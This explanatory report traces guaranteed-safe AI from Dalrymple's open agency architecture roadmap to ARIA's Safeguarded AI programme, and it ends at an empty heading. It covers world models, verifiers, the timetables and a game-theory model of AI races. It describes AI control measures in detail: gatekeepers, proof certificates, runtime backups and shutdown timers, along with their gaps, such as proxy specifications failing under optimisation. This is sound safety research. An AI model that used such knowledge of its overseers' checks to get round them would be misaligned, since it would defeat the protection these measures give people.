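# Schedules for guaranteed-safe AI, from the open agency architecture to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

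## What guaranteed-safe AI has to deliver, and what counts as a schedule for it

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers must prove how likely an AI system is to cause a defined kind of harm, or calculate a bound on that likelihood, before anyone deploys it. The proof uses a mathematical description of the environment in which the system will work. The idea borrows from aviation and nuclear power, where a safety case needs a figure for the risk of failure as well as a record of tests. Its proponents have attached dates to it almost from the start. David Dalrymple ("davidad") proposed a version called the open agency architecture in 2022, and a roadmap followed in 2023. Since mid-2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme called Safeguarded AI, which runs to the end of 2027. To judge whether any of this work ran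 late, we need to know what the researchers committed to deliver and what sort of date they gave for it.

### The three parts

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the approach. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, and producing that guarantee requires three components.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world behaves, used to compute or bound the effects of the AI system's actions. Formally, it is a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Modellers write down a single distribution if they know the odds; otherwise they include every possibility they cannot exclude, and the guarantee has to hold for each. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour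 with a set of possibilities, since they doubt anyone could build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate.

The safety specification formally states, in terms of the world model, which outcomes are unacceptable and how improbable they must be. It needs a world model because it covers effects in the world, such as harm to people, and not only the AI system's outputs. The definition also requires the thresholds to reflect society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation.

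The verifier is a procedure that checks whether the AI system meets the specification, given the world model. The best result is a proof certificate, which is evidence that comes with an answer and lets a small, trusted program check that answer. Weaker results also qualify, such as an estimate that approaches the true probability as computing time grows.

The paper grades each component by level. World models range from Level 0 (none) through Level 1 (a trained black-box simulator) and Level 3 (causal models that human experts have fully audited) to Level 5, where the specification must hold in all possible worlds and no model is necessary. Specifications run from 0 to 7, and verifiers from 0 to 10. For verifiers, Level 1 is ad hoc testing, Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. The paper puts strong guarantees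 at Level 8 and above. ARIA's minimum was slightly lower. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a revision of the programme thesis (the document in which ARIA states a programme's purpose and what it expects to fund), accepted Levels 7 to 9. At Level 7, the answer is certain to be right only in the limit of unlimited computation. A promise to deliver "a verifier" by some year is therefore quite vague unless it specifies a level.

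### A power-grid controller, worked through

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the first version of the thesis, gives a sample specification under which an AI controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. The thesis names balancing an electricity grid as one use, where the controller might decide when batteries charge and which power stations run.

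The calculation runs the world model twice for each possible future, once with the AI controller in charge and once with "do nothing" in its place. A future here means the weather, the equipment faults, the demand and everything else the controller does not decide. A future scores 1 if at least one person is harmed in the AI run but unharmed in the other, and 0 otherwise. The average score over all futures, weighted by their probability, has to be below 0.0001.

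The sample specification is stricter than it looks because it doesn't offset new harm against harm prevented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100,000 equally likely futures for the coming year. People come to harm in 300 of them under present operation and in 60 with the AI controller. In 45 of those 60, the victims would have suffered anyway, perhaps because a storm brings down the same lines. In the other 15, the controller hurts somebody new. The controller fails even though it cuts total harm by four fifths, because 15 in 100,000 is 1.5 in 10,000, which is above the limit.

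Before anyone can prove that a controller passes, they need a world model of the grid. It must cover lines, transformers, generators and batteries, whose physics engineers understand well, and also demand, weather and the behaviour of human operators, which they understand less well. Teams of people have to audit the model because the proof assumes it is accurate, so it must be written in a language that both people and proof software can read. To model "do nothing", somebody also has to write down the control room's present rules and reserves, since on a grid the phrase most naturally means carrying on with them.

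The word "harmed" also needs a definition. Grid engineers can already state some requirements precisely. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gives the examples of a voltage that must never fall below a set level and a minimum number of minutes of backup power. But these requirements only approximate what people care about. A brief dip in voltage may hurt nobody, while a planned disconnection that respects every limit could cut the power to a ventilator. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a more general definition from the theory of causation, in which an event causes harm if it brings about an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have brought about a better one. Someone still has to choose the default and put a value on every outcome, which the paper describes as "to put it mildly, a challenge" in a complex world model.

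The specification also needs a period and a range of starting conditions. The sample formula gives no period, so its 1 in 10,000 could apply to an hour or a decade. For comparison, Dalrymple cites the nuclear standard of a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year, which would be a reasonable choice for a grid.

The search for a proof can only begin now. The controller, probably a neural network, has to be expressible in the same language as the grid. The 2024 thesis lists several suitable kinds of evidence, including barrier certificates. A probabilistic barrier certificate is a function that gives every state of the grid a danger score of zero or more. If the score is at most 0.0001 in every permitted starting state, is at least 1 in every harmful state, and is not expected to rise at the next step from any state, then the chance of ever reaching a harmful state is at most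 1 in 10,000. For the comparison with doing nothing, a "state" has to describe two copies of the grid that face the same weather and faults.

Finding such a function for a real grid may be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier, and the whole programme depends on this difference. An untrusted AI system can search for the function, because a wrong certificate will fail the check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of human-written code.

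The 2024 thesis requires a bound on the failure rate that holds for every member of an infinite family of starting conditions. Simulation alone would not provide this. About 30,000 simulated years without a failure would give 95% confidence that the annual failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, but only for starting conditions drawn from the same distribution the testers used.

### What the guarantee leaves out

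Everything proved in this way is true of the model, but it applies to the real grid only as far as the model fits. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to quantify this uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

A grid controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If the model errs at most once in a million steps, the formula gives a chance of up to nearly 3 in 10,000 that it errs on a given day, about three times the probability of harm the specification allows. Keeping that chance below 1 in 10,000 for a whole year would take an error rate of about one in a billion per decision. This is a worst case, because not every modelling error hurts someone, but it suggests that the figure in a certificate could be much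 smaller than the uncertainty about the model behind it.

The framework has partial remedies. Operators can monitor the running system for signs that the model no longer fits. Simply switching off a grid controller would be unsafe, so a simpler backup has to be ready to bring the system to a safe state. Developers can also certify the controller for a limited time and require a new proof before it continues.

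Other gaps would remain even if the model were accurate. A specification that uses a proxy for harm can fail once a powerful system optimises against it. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. And a guarantee for one controller doesn't protect against an unverified AI system that somebody else builds.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair answer, though an explicit assumption can still be false. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that replaced Dalrymple's in May 2026, Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will need to audit with particular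 care.

### Dalrymple, ARIA and the technical areas

Dalrymple is a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter. According to The Gradient's *Davidad Dalrymple* (2024), he was a research fellow in technical AI safety at Oxford before he joined ARIA. ARIA is a public funding body that Parliament created, with £800m to produce results over decades. PoliticsHome's *Thinking allowed* reports that its programmes depend heavily on individual Programme Directors, who serve fixed terms of three to five years. A director publishes a thesis, gets approval from ARIA's leadership, which consults outside reviewers, and then recommends projects from open calls for proposals. The director may later expand, redirect or cancel a project, so a cancellation is an ordinary management decision and does not by itself show that the research failed. Safeguarded AI has £59m,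 according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple was its first Programme Director and is now its Technical Advisor. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, succeeded him.

ARIA divides the programme into technical areas (TAs), which it renumbered in May 2026. Ammann explains that ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning area and widened the applications area to include software-only work. The applications area then took the machine-learning area's number.

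| Work | 2024 plan | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling language, proof checker, human interface | original TA1, Scaffolding | new TA1, Tooling |
| Training AI systems to write models, find proofs and act as verifiable controllers | original TA2, Machine Learning | cancelled |
| Use on real problems | original TA3, Applications | new TA2, Applications |

"TA2" on its own in an ARIA document therefore means machine learning before May 2026 and applications afterwards. The work on how society should set acceptable risks was TA2.4 in the first version of the thesis, became TA1.4 later in 2024, and has stayed there.

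### Four kinds of date

The documents behind this work are full of years and durations, and they do not all make the same kind of claim.

Some schedules give a date by which something is needed. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis was that rival AI developers might agree to use powerful AI only inside verified systems, provided this route could end the acute risk period soon enough, which the thesis put at under 15 years. The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build an AI system that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. Sound research may miss a needed-by date and arrive too late for its purpose. The date can also move while the research stays on course, because it depends on what everyone else is doing. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes its change of plan to the speed of frontier AI and doesn't mention a late project.

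Others are forecasts of when the researchers expect something to be ready. Dalrymple's revised thesis described ARIA's work as research that could open new routes to safety in 3 to 10 years. It also included a chart that put the research and development needed for the whole route at 10 years in "reality after a successful programme", compared with 30 in "current perception". A missed expectation is a forecasting error, meaning that the problem was harder than the forecasters thought, or that they had less money or fewer people than they had assumed. If the route took 13 years instead of 10, it would still fall inside the 15. These forecasts are also often conditional. If ARIA drops part of the programme that the 10 years depended on, nobody can fairly score the forecast as right or wrong.

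The 2024 thesis set out a funding order without dates. Theory came first, followed by an early phase of applications, then machine learning, the software backend and the human interface. Dalrymple had moved applications up from last place after feedback, so that users' needs could shape the rest. Work cannot run late against an order without dates, but dropping a step can disrupt any work that depends on its results. For example, the applications teams were going to set the tests by which ARIA would judge the machine-learning work, and the backend developers were going to take their requirements from the theorists.

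Funding ends on a set date whether or not the work is done, so reaching that date is not evidence of success. Ammann gives the end of 2027 for Safeguarded AI. Any unfinished work will then need another funder. Even finished software will need maintenance, and Ammann lists who will maintain it among the programme's open questions.

One sentence can combine two of these. In 2024 Dalrymple aimed to give a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain "at the end of the programme", which sets an expected date by a funding date. If ARIA changes the programme's purpose before 2027, the original demonstration no longer counts as late, because nobody is working towards it.

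## The 2023 roadmap for the open agency architecture

Dalrymple published the open agency architecture (OAA) on 20 December 2022 without a timetable. A roadmap with dates followed in April 2023, in an annex to two other researchers' explanation of the plan. Dalrymple wrote much of the annex. The first stage was due within about five months and the last by 2029.

### How the system would work

Dalrymple, writing as davidad in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), asked what sort of AI system could help end the acute risk period ethically without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. Dalrymple proposed dividing up work that a single large model would otherwise do alone. Some components learn how the world behaves and what people want from it, others make plans, and others act. Dalrymple pointed to MuZero, a game-playing system that plans with a learned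 model of its game, as a sign that this separation need not reduce performance.

The first step is to build the world model. AI systems called modellers draft pieces of it from existing scientific knowledge, and people check each piece much as programmers review one another's code. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Ségerie, 2023), which contains the roadmap, compares the result to a combination of Google Earth, *Grand Theft Auto* and the spaceflight game *Kerbal Space Program*. The model works at several scales. If a robot is running a chemistry experiment in a room, the model has to include the chemistry, but it doesn't need to simulate molecules in most rooms.

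Other AI systems, the elicitors, help people state their wishes in the world model's formal language. Some look for futures that satisfy every stated wish but people would still hate, since any such future means that the list of wishes is incomplete.

The system then uses reinforcement learning inside the world model to search for a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The search rewards policies that meet the stated wishes, while a simulator with formal guarantees supplies bad outcomes that the model allows. Because stakeholders want different things, the search produces several candidates. A bargaining algorithm works out how well each stakeholder would do under each candidate and picks one where no stakeholder could do better without another doing worse.

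Before deployment, a model checker, serving as the verifier, must prove limits on how badly the policy could perform. Stakeholders read reports on the policy and on what would probably happen without it, then decide collectively whether to deploy it.

The last step is to deploy the policy for a limited time. The policy works at a high level of abstraction and hands detailed tasks to narrow agents with much shorter time limits. The suggested limits vary widely. Dalrymple wrote that the founding coalition might let the top-level policy run for "some number of decades" while researchers worked on a more ambitious form of alignment. Kolly and Ségerie, whose text Dalrymple proofread, give a week as an example for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow agents. Under the (1 − ε)ⁿ formula for modelling error, keeping the same confidence for 30 years as for one week would require a per-step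 error rate about 1,600 times lower.

### The four hypotheses

Dalrymple expected the plan to work if four hypotheses held.

The scientific sufficiency hypothesis is that developers can train a world model that covers enough of what matters, accurately enough, to end the acute risk period, and that a group of people can fully understand it. Dalrymple meant "understand" in the sense that scientists understand existing science. Kolly and Ségerie suggest leaving everything below quantum chemistry out of the model, arguing that an AI system that passed the checks would be too cautious to take part in risky physics experiments. They find it unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would have to cover.

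Deontic sufficiency means that people can write down conditions that an AI system could meet and that would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely, without formalising everything humans value. Dalrymple's analogy was that you can be confident that sound below 80 decibels won't damage your hearing, even if you know nothing about music. Many of the conditions would protect boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. Dalrymple accepted that the system could therefore keep people from dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary.

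The third hypothesis, feasible model-checking, is that developers can train policies whose performance a model checker can bound. AI would speed up the checking, for example by choosing which cases to examine first, but could not make it accept a false proof. Kolly and Ségerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. They were unsure, however, whether checking could scale up within a few years for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

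The time-bounded optimisation thesis is that training can produce agents that perform well up to a time limit and then stop, without locking in their effects. One method is to make the reward negative after the limit, so the agent does better by shutting down in time. Dalrymple compared this to a shutdown timer rather than a shutdown button.

If any of the hypotheses were false, Dalrymple expected this to become clear before deployment, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". A failed attempt would still take years, however, and the plan was partly a response to a shortage of time. In the comments on the post, Dalrymple said it would be better to build AI systems that people could trust as virtuous moral agents, but feared that such work would not succeed before somebody built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas.

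The post builds on an earlier statement of strategy, which Dalrymple called the Neorealist Success Model, and neither contains a calendar date. The nearest thing to a deadline is the requirement, in the model-checking hypothesis, that the method become feasible "soon enough" that a coalition able to put it into practice would be much better off switching to it.

### The four stages and their dates

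The annex gives the years in a schedule that Kolly and Ségerie introduce as an "ambitious scaling roadmap where things play out as fast as possible". Most of its dates are therefore best cases, and missing one is weaker evidence of trouble than missing an ordinary forecast.

| Stage | Goal | Date | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early research and proofs of concept | Q3 2023 | Expected-by, best case |
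| 2 | First projects inside AI companies | Q4 2023 | Expected-by, best case |
| 3 | Formal arrangement for AI labs to invest more in OAA | Late 2024 or 2025 | Expected-by, best case |
| 3 | The same | No later than 2028 | Needed-by |
| 4 | International consortium to build OAA | 2029, with planning from 2024 | Needed-by |

Stage 1 consisted mainly of projects that Dalrymple thought suitable for interns. One was to train a language model to write formal models in PRISM, a language for describing systems that involve chance. The interns would have the language model describe existing PRISM models in English, then train it on the reversed pairs to translate English into PRISM. Another project was to improve a model checker by recording the decisions produced by its hand-written rules, training a language model to imitate them, and then rewarding that model for every problem it helped to solve.

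The other two were much less like internships. One was to "figure out the meta ontology theory", which meant finding one mathematical language that could express at least seven kinds of model, including stochastic differential equations, Markov chains and probabilistic logic programs. The other was to build a toy "infra-Bayesian 'Super Mario'" and apply the same framework to smart electricity grids. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making under uncertainty that uses sets of probability distributions. Vanessa Kosoy, one of its developers, estimated that only three people in the world fully understood the series of posts that set it out. Kolly and Ségerie knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size. They sensibly wanted researchers to settle both problems before going far into the rest of the plan, but the roadmap allowed about five months for this.

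The annex calls stage 3 "the critical thing". To reach it, the plan's supporters would need well-regarded people inside the labs, introductions to chief executives, a specific request for them, and a position paper signed by famous researchers. The best-case date for this stage is about three years before the latest acceptable date.

The consortium in stage 4 had to be credible by 2029 so that people who want AI to advance quickly would not experience it as a slowdown. Dalrymple presumably expected the labs to be close to building comparable systems by then anyway. If stage 3 slipped to its 2028 limit, the labs and governments would have roughly a year to turn a funding arrangement into an international body.

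The schedule stops when the consortium would start building, so it has no date for a finished world model, a verified policy or a deployment.

### The cost and the year-long halt

Two other claims indicate how much work would have remained after 2029. Kolly and Ségerie report that Dalrymple agreed the world model would be one of humanity's most significant science projects but believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that cost billions of dollars. His estimate assumed that AI would do most of the labour. The modellers would go through some 2 million scientific papers, of which only a handful would contain crucial information. Kolly and Ségerie thought this would be only a bit harder for an AI system than writing a game like *Microsoft Flight Simulator*. They give no breakdown of the cost, so the estimate is hard to check. ARIA later provided £59m,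 far less than the collider cost, but this was for research and demonstrations and could not have tested the estimate.

The second claim was Kolly and Ségerie's own criticism. They thought the major labs would have to stop developing ever larger models for at least a year, or longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing. The halt has no calendar date because it depends on what AI can do. They wrote that the plan was impossible with the models of 2023 and needed systems very close to AGI. They thought an AI able to write the world model would already be beyond the level needed to publish at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and they treated that level as the threshold at which AI could start improving itself.

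The labs would therefore have to stop at about the time when continuing was most tempting. Such a halt is also hard to reconcile with a consortium that was not supposed to feel like a slowdown. If AGI arrived early, or one major lab refused to join, the plan could fail quickly no matter how well the research had gone.

### The AI Objectives Institute's prototype

Work on a smaller version of the plan could begin before near-AGI. The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research lab founded by the internet security pioneer Peter Eckersley, announced in *Introducing the AI Objectives Institute's Research* (2023) that it was implementing a proof-of-concept OAA prototype. It planned to begin by showing that a modular system could match or beat the single large models of the time in limited learning environments.

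*Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture* (Turan, Collins and colleagues) set out the details on 10 May 2023. Dalrymple and Ségerie contributed. The group wanted a simple system that kept people involved throughout and could help institutions with decisions such as dividing up a research fund or a public budget.

Suppose a town has a list of proposals and a fixed amount of money. A language model turns a plain description of the problem into a formal one, where an option is any way of giving each proposal zero pounds or more without exceeding the total. Experts write down what they expect the options to lead to, and in the smallest version this council of experts is the whole world model. Residents name what they care about, the system suggests a measure for each item (such as the Gini coefficient for fairness), and residents set the weights with sliders.

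A solver then looks for the Nash bargain, which is the option that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get if they failed to agree. As an invented example, suppose two residents each score 10 if their favourite project gets all the money, 0 if the other's does, and 7 if the projects share it. In the two-person code that Dalrymple had already written, the fallback was to let a randomly chosen person decide, which is worth 5 to each resident on average. Sharing gives both a gain of 2, so the solver recommends it.

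Turan and colleagues divided the work into nine sub-projects and gave none of them a deadline. One concerned verified reinforcement learning, but they left most of the work on model-checking and simulation to others. Even a finished prototype would have tested the bargaining and the collection of preferences far more than the proofs. They reported promising results in low dimensions from a few days of early experiments by Dalrymple and three colleagues, who tried methods for splitting continuous quantities into the finite number of states that a model checker like PRISM needs.

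No public prototype has turned up since. The institute's funding and publicity went to other projects, mainly Talk to the City, which uses language models to group and summarise people's answers to open questions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Objectives Institute* (2023) records a recommended grant of $500,000 that October for Talk to the City and Moral Mirror, another project. In March 2024 the institute's entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, *AI • Objectives • Institute* (2023), listed Talk to the City but no OAA prototype. Turan left in 2024 to run the forecasting company Metaculus, and the Federation of American Scientists' biography, *Vehbi Deger Turan*, mentions only Talk to the City from Turan's time at the institute.

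Ségerie later wrote that people at the institute had probably "tried something at some point", but knew of nothing publicly available. So the institute may well have built part of the prototype, but it is hard to tell how far it got.

### What had happened by late 2026

Ségerie reviewed the roadmap around the start of 2025 in a comment below the original explanation, calling it an informal personal opinion. Ségerie was a sympathetic reviewer, having co-written the explanation and contributed to the prototype plan. On whether the work was on track, Ségerie wrote, "Weirdly, yes for the non-technical aspects, no for the technical ones?" Ségerie still considered the plan the only one that could produce an AI system powerful enough to end the acute risk period, and liked that it could do so somewhat democratically, but thought it probably wouldn't be ready in time.

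The stage 1 research projects missed their deadline of the third quarter of 2023. In late November of that year, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, a survey of the field, estimated, with a question mark, that about five people were working full-time on Dalrymple's agenda. It summarised the year's output as "Several teams working out the details a bit more". More than a year after the deadline, Ségerie described the common modelling language as work in progress at ARIA. The roadmap had assigned this task to interns, but ARIA had by then hired a large team of mathematicians for it. Language models had more or less learned to write PRISM without a dedicated project. Ségerie's verdict was "Nope" on both the model-checker heuristics and the infra-Bayesian *Super Mario*.

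I would not read much into the missed best-case date for the modelling language, because that was a research problem of unknown difficulty. The missing toy example is more worrying. Ségerie argued that someone should have built it within two years if it was simple, and that people considering the plan needed to know if it was not. The lack of prototypes was Ségerie's main reason for not recommending this kind of agenda to policymakers. Another reviewer, who was much more doubtful about the plan as a whole, also wanted small prototypes before more mathematics, and expected them to fail.

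It is also possible that nobody knew what to build. Neither Kosoy nor a commenter who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year knew what an infra-Bayesian *Super Mario* could mean. According to a later comment, an ARIA funding call did ask for a demonstration of its safety system in a video game. There is no record that the original toy model, or the language model trained to guide a model checker, had appeared by late 2026.

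There is less evidence about stage 2. No AI company is publicly known to have started an OAA project in the last quarter of 2023, though a small internal project could easily have gone unannounced. The November 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* named Eckersley's estate, a future backer of the non-profit Atlas Computing, and the British state as the funders. By the time of the review, Ségerie thought this stage no longer served a purpose, because Dalrymple could pay for the early research from ARIA's budget without first persuading the labs.

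Ségerie judged stage 3 to be "almost here" because of ARIA's money and the position paper. I think that was too generous. The paper was real progress, and it was on time. It grew out of a meeting in Berkeley that the research organisation FAR.AI describes in *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, and it came out in May 2024 as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among its supporters. One commenter credited Kolly and Ségerie's explanation with leading them to work on it. But a position paper was only one of the preparations for stage 3. The stage itself was a joint commitment by AI labs, and ARIA is a public funder, not a lab.

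No such commitment had appeared by the end of 2025. Several companies could hardly have made one unnoticed, so it is fairly safe to say that none was made. When ARIA interviewed Dalrymple about the change of plan in November 2025, the frontier companies came up as possible users of ARIA's open-source tools. They might also train their models on the accompanying verification problems. This is a much smaller role than the roadmap had given them. The 2028 limit has not passed, but there was still no sign of an arrangement in late 2026.

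The stage 4 consortium is not due until 2029. Planning for it should have begun in 2024, but any private conversations would have left little trace. Ségerie found international coordination to be an even bigger bottleneck than expected, and noted that politicians would still not seriously consider a "CERN for AI". The 2029 date may never be properly tested, because in March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to the 2022 post describing it as largely outdated by the ARIA programme thesis, and stopped using "OAA" as the name of a particular plan.

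## What ARIA's 2024 thesis promised, and by when

The programme thesis that replaced the open agency architecture has far fewer dates than the 2023 roadmap. Dalrymple published version 1.0 in February 2024 and revised it twice that year. He tied one result to the end of the programme and put the funding calls in order without dating them. His limit of "<15 years" for the whole route comes from a small game-theory model in an appendix and is not a forecast of how long the research would take.

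### How a gatekeeper would work

AI developers commonly evaluate a new model by measuring how often it gives unsafe answers to a fixed set of questions, and red-team it by asking skilled users to provoke the worst output they can. Dalrymple accepted that both methods can uncover problems, but thought that a clean result gives little assurance about prompts nobody tried. Users can also chain many calls to a model, which multiplies the untested cases.

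The thesis proposes a gatekeeper, an AI system that lets a second AI system act only when the second system's safety has been verified. The gatekeeper would use several AI models and a proof checker in sequence.

Developers start with one frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and train several copies of it further for different jobs. One copy discusses risks and benefits with the people affected and drafts parts of the safety specification. Others draft parts of the world model from scientific papers, measurements or conversations with experts. Every draft goes into a version-control system like those programmers use, and people audit it before it becomes part of the model. Dalrymple wanted to limit these drafting copies to roughly human-level ability, presumably so that the auditors could keep up with them.

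Another copy is trained to do the work itself, for example as the grid controller, and may be far more capable than any human. Training rewards good performance and makes the controller easier to verify, for instance by shrinking its network. A further model then searches for a proof certificate showing that the chance of harm stays below the agreed limit from every permitted starting condition. If the proof checker accepts the certificate, the operators can deploy the controller.

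Most of these parts have counterparts in the open agency architecture, but the world model is much smaller. A gatekeeper for a power grid needs a model of that grid and whatever affects it, while the older plan needed a model of everything relevant to ending the acute risk period.

A single proof that covers every situation in advance may be impossible to find, so Dalrymple also allowed checking while the system runs. Suppose the controller proposes to discharge a large battery at full power. Before the command goes out, the verifier must show that a simple backup controller could very probably still bring the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier cannot show this in time, the backup takes over immediately. This is safe because the verifier showed one step earlier that the backup could very probably recover from the present state.

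In version 1.2, Dalrymple made such a backup a standard part of the design. The backup would perform less well than the main controller but meet the safety specification in a wider range of situations. A slow verifier would reduce performance, since the backup would be in control much of the time, and a grid operator might then see little reason to install the system.

### The demonstration due at the end

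Dalrymple wanted the narrow-domain demonstration at the end of the programme to show an AI system improving on existing operations in both performance and robustness. The system could run those operations directly or only advise the people running them. Besides electricity grids, the suggested domains were supply chains, clinical trials and the allocation of 5G radio channels.

The domain also had to be one where full deployment was estimated to be worth billions of pounds, though the demonstration itself could be small and earn nothing. Elsewhere the thesis specifies applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The two figures are consistent, because £100 million a year for ever is worth about £1.9 billion at the 5.33% interest rate that Dalrymple used in the appendix.

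The thesis is less clear about how close to real use the demonstration had to come. The goal for the machine-learning area was a controller with proven safety bounds that outperformed uncertified controllers in simulation. The applications area had a harder goal, that some organisation would keep a gatekeeper-protected system in production. Dalrymple wrote that success in any one of the three technical areas would be valuable, and success in all three would show a viable path to safe transformative AI. This is a reasonable way to fund uncertain research, but it makes the promise hard to break outright.

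Dalrymple's criteria also favoured tractable problems. They required settled science, good enough measurements, fairly predictable behaviour and an existing method to compare against. These were sensible conditions for a programme of about three and a half years, but success with 5G channels would have been weak evidence that anyone could model a pandemic or an arms race. A plan to end the acute risk period would probably need such models.

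### The order of the funding calls

The thesis put its calls in order but gave no dates. The first was for theorists, who would each start with one or two projects and might drop them within months if a better problem appeared. Small grants for work on applications would follow, so that teams could learn what users needed, find data and design tests. Next would come money for preparing a full proposal for a single machine-learning institution. One or two software organisations would then work out with the theorists what the backend had to do, and a much larger award would follow if that went well. The call for the human interface would come last.

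The main change Dalrymple announced in version 1.1 was to move the applications call up from last place. Version 1.2 kept the new order and added a call for two to four social-science teams to work on how people should set acceptable risks. In it, Dalrymple also replaced the separate machine-learning projects with four objectives for one organisation, and accepted some weaker kinds of guarantee. The subtitle changed from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "Constructing safety by design". ARIA's file of version 1.2 still has "v1.1" at the top, so a reference to version 1.1 can mean either text.

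ARIA (2024) came closest to a timetable when it announced, while the theory call was open, that calls in all three areas would follow "in the coming months". Dalrymple opened the theory call on 11 April 2024, and the applications call followed on 7 August. The machine-learning call is dated 2 April 2025, ten months after the theory call closed. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* gives 9 April 2025 as the application date for the backend and interface. If that was a closing date, as seems likely, ARIA asked for software proposals before machine-learning proposals, the reverse of the planned order.

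The ten-month gap left little time for the machine-learning work. ARIA cancelled that area in November 2025, when the programme had about two years left.

### Where the 15 years comes from

The 15-year figure belongs to an argument about rivals. Suppose two companies or countries are developing superhuman AI. Each can take the safe route, using it only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the acute risk period is over, or the mainstream route, with no such restriction. Dalrymple hoped that ARIA's research would help to create a scientific consensus on four points:

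- the safe route is feasible;
- it could eventually protect humanity against rogue AI systems;
- it would take less than 15 years, after which it would be safe to release superhuman AI agents;
- it would meanwhile provide more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

He argued that with that consensus, neither rival would gain by abandoning the safe route as long as the other stayed on it. Game theorists call such a combination of choices a Nash equilibrium.

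Dalrymple tested this with a two-player game in Appendix B. Winning the race with a mainstream design that works as intended is worth 1, and a catastrophic accident is worth 0 to everyone. The chance of an accident is 50% with a mainstream design and 0.6% with a safe one. A player who loses to a mainstream design that works as intended gets 10% of the winner's value. If only one player chooses the safe design, that player has a 5% chance of finishing first. If both choose the same design, their chances are equal. If a safe design wins, the loser gets at least 99% of what the winner gets, because Dalrymple assumed its developers would share the benefits.

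The safe route also has a cost in delay, which depends on how long it takes (T, in years) and on the fraction of mainstream value that it provides in the meantime (α₀). Dalrymple discounted future value at 5.33% a year, the US federal funds rate at the time, so a pound one year away counts for γ = 1/1.0533 of a pound today. At that rate, the first T years contain a share 1 − γ^T of all discounted future value, and the time after them contains γ^T. The safe route provides a fraction α₀ of the first part and all of the second, so its total value relative to successful mainstream AI is

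α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

Dalrymple calculated α for a route that takes 10 years and provides 16.9% of mainstream value in the meantime. Ten years of discounting gives γ^10 ≈ 0.595, so α ≈ 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66, which means the delay reduces the total value by about a third.

Each player can then expect the following:

| Own choice | Rival takes the safe route | Rival takes the mainstream route |
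|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream route | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Most of the 0.51 comes from multiplying a 95% chance of winning by a 50% chance of avoiding an accident, which gives 0.475. The remaining 0.03 or so comes from the small chance that the safe player wins and shares the benefits. If both players take the mainstream route, each has an even chance of receiving 1 or 0.1, and the accident risk halves that expected value to 0.28.

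If the rival takes the safe route, a player gets 0.66 by doing the same and 0.51 by taking the mainstream route. If the rival takes the mainstream route, a player gets 0.28 by joining the race and only 0.08 by staying safe. Both players staying safe is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for hares if they doubt one another. In this example, a player should choose the safe route only if it thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to do the same.

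UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, describes another model of the AI race that supports part of this reasoning. If one company convincingly commits to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. Without such a commitment, companies may keep racing even when they expect the result to be worse than having no advanced AI, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

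The 15-year limit depends on when defecting becomes worth more than mutual safety, which with Dalrymple's numbers is when α falls below about 0.505. If the safe route provides 5% of mainstream value in the meantime, α reaches that level after 14.2 years. At 14 years, mutual safety is worth 0.504 to each player and defecting is worth 0.500. At 15 years the values are 0.481 and 0.499, so each player would defect. The thesis's limit of "<15 years" is therefore slightly high, since a safe route lasting the full 15 years would have to provide nearly 9% of mainstream value.

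The limit arises because a 50% accident risk roughly halves the value of going mainstream, so rivals will accept a delay that loses them up to half of the value of the future. At 5.33% interest, money takes about 13 years to double, so half of all discounted value lies more than 13 years away. Rivals would accept a wait of 13.1 years even if the safe route provided nothing until the end, so the benefits along the way add little to the limit.

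### A limit on patience

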